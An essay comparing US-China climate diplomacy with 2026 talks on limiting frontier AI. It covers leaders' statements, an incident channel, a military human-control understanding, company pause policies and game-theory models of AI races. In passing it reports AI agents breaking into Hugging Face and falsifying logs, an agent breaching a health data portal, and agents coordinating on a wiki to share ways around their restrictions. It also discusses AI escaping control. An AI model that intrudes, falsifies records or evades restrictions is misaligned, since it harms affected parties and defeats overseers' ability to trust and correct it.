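Although 69 per cent of the world's people say they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, a survey answer doesn't commit them to paying, and fewer actually do. The groups that decide climate policy are also much smaller than the public. In 1997 the senators who opposed Kyoto were answering to coal miners, farmers and manufacturers who expected to pay for it, and a national sample contains few such people. The surveys can still test a leader's claim that the public will not let the country go first. On this evidence,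 a leader who says so is more likely to be describing opposition from an industry or a few dozen legislators.

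## What limits have the United States and China refused in AI talks?

At Kyoto in 1997, American and Chinese delegates had a draft treaty with numbers and dates, and a mandate from Berlin to finish it that year. The two governments have neither a draft treaty nor a mandate for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so their refusals are harder to identify precisely. The refusals appear in speeches, television interviews and summit statements, most made between September and November 2026, and in several the governments were responding to American companies rather than to each other.

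### Washington's objections

According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, the heads of some American AI companies were calling for a slower pace and for cooperation with China.

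President Trump answered that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States. He has often said that the country that leads on AI "wins", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His argument resembles the Senate's complaint in 1997 that a treaty would restrain Americans while China kept growing. This objection should disappear if China accepted the same rules, but Trump did not say he would drop it in that case.

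David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, went further, telling Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise anyway: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The first claim blames China for the lack of a deal, but if the second is true, a Chinese offer would have changed nothing. China could have met Robert Byrd's demand by accepting a binding target, whereas Sacks left it no way to satisfy him.

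Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side in AI talks with China. In September he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said AI companies could slow their own development at any time, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He was treating a slowdown as a matter for the companies to decide. In November he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By that reasoning, limiting American companies would make the country less safe.

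Trump gave the plainest refusal that same month in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" or SI. He conceded that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he also said the United States would not let such regulation happen. He had earlier warned against rules that held back only Americans, but in Shenzhen he also rejected global rules, which would hold back China too.

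The administration does want some restraint from the companies, but only if it is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In the terms used in the climate talks, the accord is a pledge. Its reported provisions set no ceiling on what the companies may build and don't depend on what China does.

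### Beijing's position

On 14 September China's Foreign Ministry responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for slower AI development. The ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". The state-run newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Those words are a criticism of the essay, but they don't show whether China would slow down. Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so Beijing could object to that and still be open to a slowdown on other terms. The Associated Press quotes no Chinese official refusing a slowdown outright, and its only source for the claim that China had already refused one is Sacks himself.

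President Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate better against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

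Xi's formula applies to both countries, but it sets no limit on the size or capability of companies' models and requires no prior testing. A few days earlier, Bessent had similarly spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Neither statement required a change in policy.

The clearest demand that the other side go first came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media. Shortly before the September summit, it posted that the two countries could have substantive discussions only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. The United States would have trouble showing this through a voluntary accord. The demand was also stricter than what developing countries had asked for at Berlin, where they negotiated before rich countries had cut any emissions.

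The demand did not hold up the talks. Within days, although Washington had proved nothing about its rules, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. After the summit the same account, Yuyuan Tantian, suggested topics for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months before. Either the demand was a bargaining position or the account never spoke for the negotiators.

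China objects strongly to limits that Washington puts on it. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The next day Beijing warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The warning did not include an offer to accept limits in exchange for chips. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting left out the chip dispute.

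The two governments also disagree about who should take part in AI talks. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, and Xi has asked the BRICS countries to speed up work on a global framework for governing AI. Trump rejects global regulation and prefers to deal only with Xi.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

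Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first exchange on AI as part of their trade talks in September. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The AI passages in the American and Chinese statements are nearly the same, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text still called it AI. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi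 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Neither text obliges a government to restrain an AI company or explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

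Even sharing news of AI incidents would take some regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A president who opposes anything that might "control" AI would have to order American companies to disclose their accidents. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted reporting deadlines and some consequence for a side that failed to report.

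On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue would help both countries avoid misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not propose a rule that a model must pass a test before a company may release it.

### Human control of military decisions

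Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should go ahead without a person involved.

So far only one government has described the agreement, and VOA notes that it was in none of the written statements after the talks. China's foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement Bessent described is much broader than its precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

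If Xi did agree, the understanding is the closest thing to a mutual limit in these talks, because both armed forces would accept the same restraint at the same time. But nobody has said what counts as a major operation. Human involvement could mean that a commander confirms every strike, or that a commander approves a whole campaign once and software picks the targets. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

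Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that unless the limits are clear, commanders under pressure in a war could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The rule would matter most under that pressure. The United States also plans to expand its military use of AI and drones through an Autonomous Warfare Command. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced the plans on 30 September, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

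Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two leaders could reach it. It covers how armed forces use AI and would not slow the development of any model.

### "Joint guardrails"

On 20 November, Trump told reporters back in Washington that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He was under some pressure at home, where technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Nobody has announced what the guardrails are, when the two governments will negotiate them or how they would apply.

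Trump also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition is as open-ended as the Senate's 1997 test of serious economic harm.

These remarks can be consistent with the speech in Shenzhen. Trump may object to rules that many countries write but accept light ones that he and Xi write between them. Or he may just have been describing a friendly conversation. There is no published text to show which explanation is right.

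### Was there a November session, and what could the G20 add?

Both governments had said that the next exchange under the AI dialogue would take place in November, but China was slow to name a day. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the new body would first meet, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Three days before that date, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the session as due in November.

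It is unconfirmed whether the session took place. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but they also covered trade, Taiwan and other subjects in the same hour, so they could hardly have worked through the definition of an incident.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December, which Trump is hosting at his family's resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The formal agenda does not favour limits. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and put deregulation, energy and innovation in AI at the centre.

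News is more likely to come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington saw the summit largely as a setting for one. The two leaders could use the meeting to say what their guardrails are, but their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and may take up much of the time.

Chan told the news agency AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump felt sure the United States was ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, suspects the September results were already close to the most that relations between the two countries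 would allow.

### How much of this is a mutual condition?

These statements can be sorted by the three demands from the Berlin conference: "you first", "both together" (we will if you will) and "neither" (no limits on anyone). Several fit only loosely.

| Statement | Closest demand | What the rival could do to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September: regulation would help China overtake | Both together, by implication | Accept the same rules, though he never said that would be enough |
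| Sacks, September: nobody can verify Chinese compliance | Neither | Nothing, by his own account |
| Trump, Shenzhen: no "globalist" regulation | Neither | Nothing |
| Bessent, 20 November: humans in major military decisions | Both together | Follow the same rule, once somebody defines it |
| Trump, 20 November: joint guardrails | Both together | Unknown, since he named none |
| Yuyuan Tantian, September: American rules must work on American companies | You first | Enforce safety rules at home before talking |
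| Foreign Ministry, September: against "fearmongering" | None of them | Drop the hostile tone, at least |
| Xi, September and November: AI under human control | Both together, but with no limit | Agree, as Bessent more or less has |

The idea that both countries should act together appears four times in these statements, but never as a condition specific enough for an outsider to check, as the Senate's Byrd-Hagel condition was. Neither government offers in them to accept a particular limit on frontier AI in exchange for one from its rival. Trump's guardrails come closest, but they have no content yet.

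Most of the remaining American statements are plain refusals. Trump, Sacks and Bessent each gave a reason against limits that would still apply if China offered to match them: limits would damage the technology's potential, compliance would be impossible to check, and the United States needs to stay ahead. The official Chinese record contains less refusal, but no offer either. Xi supports an aim that requires no concession from him, and the one real condition comes from an account that does not formally represent his government.

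Neither government has made a serious proposal, and some of these positions might change if one did. China could weaken Trump's argument about the race by offering a limit that inspectors could check. The United States could ask Xi which systems he would forbid, to test his talk of human control.

The United States already limits Chinese AI without China's consent by withholding chips. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support this view. He told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, and he promised to tighten the restrictions. If Washington believes China is that far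 behind, it has little reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for Chinese limits.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate set the mutual condition of 1997. In the AI debate, some members of Congress have called for limits without mentioning China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress could not wait until 2027 to pause the development of advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence.

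In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed two bills, one of them called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces as they adopt AI. As Frudd describes them, the bills would impose no requirements on China, and Congress has not passed either one. They partly overlap with the Shenzhen understanding, so passing them would give China a written American rule to compare with its own.

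Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China could be slow, and that California could go first in building trust and a framework for others to adopt.

### Companies that will not pause alone

American AI companies make a similar argument about one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

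If every company adopted that rule, at most one would ever pause, because only one can be well ahead of all the others, and it would have reason to start again once the rest caught up. In a close race no company would pause, however poor the safeguards, and each could truthfully say that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful one.

Amodei's essay in September was partly an attempt to get out of this. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Within days, Sam Altman, who runs its main rival, OpenAI, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice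 compared with slowing down, and Anthropic is still waiting for others before it commits to a slowdown.

OpenAI has paused some training without making the pauses conditional on its competitors. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more training in September, after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. But OpenAI was responding to a loss of control over its own agents, which gave it reasons to stop that its rivals didn't share.

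Amodei's terms for China are harder to reconcile with a joint slowdown. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chips. Suppose that Chinese companies are a year behind and both countries halve their pace. The Chinese would need two years instead of one to reach today's American level, and the Americans would still be just as far ahead. Tighter chip restrictions would widen the gap. Americans who fear a Chinese lead may accept a slowdown only if it keeps China behind, and China would have to agree to that for as long as the slowdown lasted. Amodei told CBS that the longer-term aim was to work together on a "speed limit" for AI progress, which he expected to be very difficult.

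## How far does the climate comparison hold for AI?

For fourteen years the United States and China could each refuse a climate limit by pointing at the other, and either could now do the same over AI. But the two problems differ in ways that change how much a country gains by refusing. A limit on frontier AI should be easier to agree on than a limit on emissions in some respects, but looks much harder in others.

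| Question | Climate | Frontier AI | Is a deal easier or harder for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a state lose by holding back alone? | Some growth and some factories | Perhaps its military position, if a lead is decisive | Harder |
| Whom does the harm reach first? | Everyone, much of it decades later | Often the developer and its own country | Easier |
| How many have to agree? | Dozens of large emitters | Two states and a handful of companies, for now | Easier |
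| How fast do things change? | Power stations last for decades | A lead lasts for months | Harder |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, if the statistics are honest | They can see large data centres, but not what runs inside | Mixed |
| What does the laggard give up? | Cheap energy for growth | The chance to catch up | Depends on the kind of limit |

### The price of holding back alone

The European Commission put the cost of Europe's 2020 climate target at about a third of 1 per cent of output, and Europe could have dropped the target if the cost had turned out higher. Many people in Washington think falling behind in AI would be far worse and impossible to reverse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this belief spread after the release of ChatGPT. Officials came to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental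 work, would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, and used chips to do so.

If they were right, free riding is worth much more in AI than in climate. A country that keeps burning coal while its rival cuts back gets cheaper electricity, but one that keeps training models while its rival holds back might get the power to dictate to that rival. In that case, neither country could believe the other's promise to follow its lead in accepting limits.

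*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up in a race of this kind. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

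A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

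With *μ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also raises it, because a leader that knows a rival is close will drop precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This partly supports Americans who want a bigger lead so that they can be careful without falling behind. But if chip restrictions double both the lead and the enmity, the leader is no more careful than before.

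No team in the model can stay out of the race or sign an agreement. The results therefore show the harm from racing, but not whether teams would keep an agreement.

### Is it a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two beliefs held by advocates of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this. They argue that these beliefs make racing foolish. A nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the country that built it, if it escaped control. The people controlling it could also overrule their own government.

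On this view, even the winner of an AI race would probably lose. Each government would prefer that neither race and would race only if it expected the other to, which makes this an assurance game. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If we also assume that holding back alone is worth 0, how much trust restraint requires depends on how much a state would gain by racing while its rival held back.

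| Value of racing while the rival holds back | How sure a state must be of its rival before it holds back too |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman put the value of racing alone low. Anyone who thinks a decisive lead is worth more than 10 is in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust makes no difference. The value is really an average of a good result and a disaster. If a clean victory is worth 20 and a disaster −100, racing alone falls below 10 once the chance of disaster passes one in twelve. If the disaster counts only as 0, the chance has to pass one in two. (Apart from the 10 and the 1, these numbers are invented.)

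They also explain why a government that fears superintelligence may still build it. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5 per cent would reverse their choice, even if it left China some room to cheat.

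Root (2026) starts from the opposite assumption in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, and that whether they hold today is a separate question.

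Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, which came out two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That claim depends on enforcement if a state would do better still by racing while its rival holds back. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

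Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt (also called an assurance game), in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In their comparison, the stag partly represents avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Two governments could badly want this modest goal and still refuse to limit what their companies build.

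Much of this disagreement is about beliefs rather than logic. A government that takes the risk of shared catastrophe seriously is in an assurance game, while one that believes mainly in a decisive lead is in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump and Bessent talk as if they believe in the lead. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) says Chinese policymakers don't expect revolutionary superintelligence soon. They may therefore believe in neither the catastrophe nor the lead. To them, an American offer of mutual restraint could easily look like a trick to keep China behind.

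### Where the harm falls and who has to agree

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released. Semafor's *How climate affects US-China competition* (2026) reports that extreme weather threatens infrastructure and supply chains in the two largest emitters. But each country gets only part of the benefit of its own cuts.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board and posted on it about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions (Khalid, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*). Khalid points out that neither this episode nor the Hugging Face attack involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer.

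If a developer is likely to be among the first victims of its own AI, it has a reason to restrain itself whatever its rivals do. In the prisoner's dilemma used for climate, a country that cut emissions lost 5, and each side gained 3. If a country lost 5 by limiting AI but spared itself a loss of 6, it would adopt the limit even if no other country did. OpenAI's pauses in training fit this pattern, but engineered diseases and cyberattacks on other countries don't, because the developer may escape the damage.

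American AI accidents can also make Beijing less willing to accept limits. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, said that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

An AI agreement would need far fewer parties than a climate agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states with data centres and chip plants could build superintelligence, namely the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the United States and China cannot make AI safe by themselves, because measures such as better physical security at biological laboratories have to be worldwide.

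An agreement also needs more parties once a model is published. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and modify, and according to the podcast, their share of the modified models on Hugging Face is roughly 70 per cent. Two governments could be enough to limit the training of frontier models, but limiting how people use published models would require nearly every government.

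### Ten years of talks against a seven-month lead

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Kyoto entered into force almost ten years after the Berlin Mandate, about seventeen times as long as that lead. The Paris Agreement took nearly five years from the Durban mandate to enter into force. A company can build a frontier data centre in as little as four months.

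Negotiators could hardly set a numerical limit at the start of such talks that would still make sense at the end. Finke compares AI with the ozone layer, where governments signed a convention in 1985 that committed them to research and left limits for later. That was tolerable because the damage grew slowly. For AI, Finke instead proposes that limits apply from the first day and that governments use the following years to decide when to relax them.

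The speed of AI development also makes delay more harmful. While the United States and China argued over climate, each year of delay added to the damage, but later cuts could still prevent more. If there is a level of AI capability beyond which companies lose control of their systems, an agreement signed after they reach it would achieve very little.

### What inspectors could check

At Copenhagen, outsiders needed honest figures for both emissions and economic output to check China's intensity target. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to monitor. Katzke and Futerman argue that building superintelligence with today's methods would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help with monitoring. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder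 to find.

They are much less hopeful about AI in general. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors can't tell military from civilian uses, or when inspections would reveal too much about a country's armed forces, and ordinary AI has both problems. They argue that superintelligence could be an exception because a project to build it would look different from everyday AI work. The events of 2026 make this less convincing, because the models that alarmed people came from the same companies and research programmes as the ones on sale.

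David Sacks's claim that nobody can verify Chinese compliance is therefore too strong for very large training runs but closer to the truth for activity inside a running data centre. A missed violation may also matter more in AI than in climate. If China had hidden some of its emissions for a year, the atmosphere would scarcely have changed, but a year of secret training could be enough to win the AI race if a lead is decisive.

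Inspection is risky if it shows the leader that a rival is close behind, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model this makes the leader less careful. It would be best for inspectors to report only whether each side had kept to the limit, not how good its models were.

### Limits that keep the laggard behind

Kyoto set each country's limit relative to its own 1990 emissions, which let the largest emitters keep the highest limits. An AI agreement could similarly preserve the leader's advantage, or it could reduce it.

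If both countries slow down proportionally, China stays as far behind as it is now. Finke instead assumes a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If governments set the cap at today's American level, China could reach it in roughly seven months, provided it could get the chips. After that, only better data and algorithms would separate the two countries. The United States would lose most of its lead in the first year of a deal meant to last five years.

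A third method is to write the ranking into the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan accepted the ratio but resented it, and in 1934 gave notice that it was leaving.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a slowdown that makes it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Like the tariff in the assurance game, this threat would make refusal expensive. But if the deal still left China second, China would have the same reason to leave that Japan had, as soon as it could afford the lost trade.

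The trouble on the American side is that nobody has said how big a lead would be enough. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how big that lead should be, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have repeatedly trailed American ones in tests over the past year, yet Qian found that people kept citing other Chinese strengths as proof that China was catching up. One is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

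A demand for a lead in AI that doesn't specify the lead's size is as hard to satisfy as Bill Clinton's demand for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. According to China-US Focus, the American and Chinese governments are suspicious of each other, and each first asks whether a joint proposal would help the other.

### Did fear change China's climate policy?

In his article, Kyle Chan looks for a way round this suspicion. He argues that China acted on climate when its leaders came to see warming as a threat to China itself, and that foreign demands had achieved little before then. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, and officials feared anything that might slow growth. Some commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy". Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects of warming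 on China. In 2006 they reported that warming already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan thinks AI safety will have to become a domestic priority in the same way.

The dates fit only loosely. A year after the report, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first, and at Copenhagen China refused to name a year when its emissions would peak. Chan himself says that talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan. He allows that censorship may have contributed. By then, China also had a clean technology industry to protect.

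There are at least three other explanations for the change.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of climate damage | Carbon targets; the 2025 pledge to cut total emissions | China's refusals in 2009; the coal it still plans to burn |
| Energy security | Electric cars and renewables in place of imported oil and gas | Efforts to replace coal, which China has in abundance |
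| Industrial policy | Support for solar panels, batteries and electric cars | Emission cuts in steel and cement |
| Smog | Limits on coal around the big cities | Targets for carbon dioxide, which does not cause smog |

John Kerry, a former senator and secretary of state, favours energy security as the explanation. He told The Guardian's *John Kerry* (2026) that China had realised it depended far too much on other countries' oil and gas. The same article puts China's clean-technology exports in 2025 at more than $220 billion, which supports industrial policy as a motive, and The Wire China's *China's Climate Focus is Shifting from Carbon Cuts to Green Tech Dominance* (2026) argues that this motive is growing. Chan answers the energy-security argument by pointing to China's efforts to move away from coal. But Down To Earth's *China is set to unveil its 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that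 the draft plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps coal plants in use for energy security.

Chan is probably right that foreign pressure did not cause China's shift, because all four explanations for it are domestic, although foreign customers did help by buying the solar panels. His claim about fear is weaker. The other three explanations each involve a benefit to China besides a safer climate, such as cleaner air, fewer oil imports or a new export industry. A cap on frontier AI offers no comparable reward, so fear would have to be nearly the only motive for accepting one.

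China's leaders already show some fear of AI's risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and founded an AI safety institute in June 2025. In a July 2026 speech, Xi raised existential risk and called for new laws and monitoring. Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source* concludes from the speech that he cares more about AI's long-term development than about racing to build the most advanced model. If so, China might mind a slowdown less than Americans assume.

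A serious accident in China might move its government further. The podcast with Schaefer names such an accident as the event that could change Beijing's policy on publishing models. But it also suggests, based on the experience of COVID-19, that China would close itself off rather than tell other countries what had happened. Chan's route could therefore lead to strict Chinese limits that foreigners aren't allowed to check, and Washington would then have no reason to match them.

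### A treaty that waits for named states

A minimum-participation clause can also name the states that have to join. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests lists 44 states that must all ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, so the treaty has never come into force. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

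An AI treaty could take effect once the United States and China ratified it, so that no third country could block it. Requiring ratification by countries that make chips or chipmaking machines as well would close loopholes, but it would also give each of them a veto. A threshold based on a share of the world's computing power, like Kyoto's share of emissions, would not help much, since a deal that lacked either the United States or China would be nearly pointless.

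The clause puts no pressure on either country to sign soon. Until both have signed, both can keep building, and whichever is gaining ground has a reason to delay. A deadline would help a little, because the offer would expire if it went unsigned, and everyone could see which country had let that happen.

### Terms for leaving

Finke surveyed eight treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none included a condition for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

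Finke's plan would cap computing power for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which faster development would be safe, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. A member could also leave because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke chose four months to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that the other members could respond to a newcomer before it overtook them. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, which is longer than the American lead in AI.

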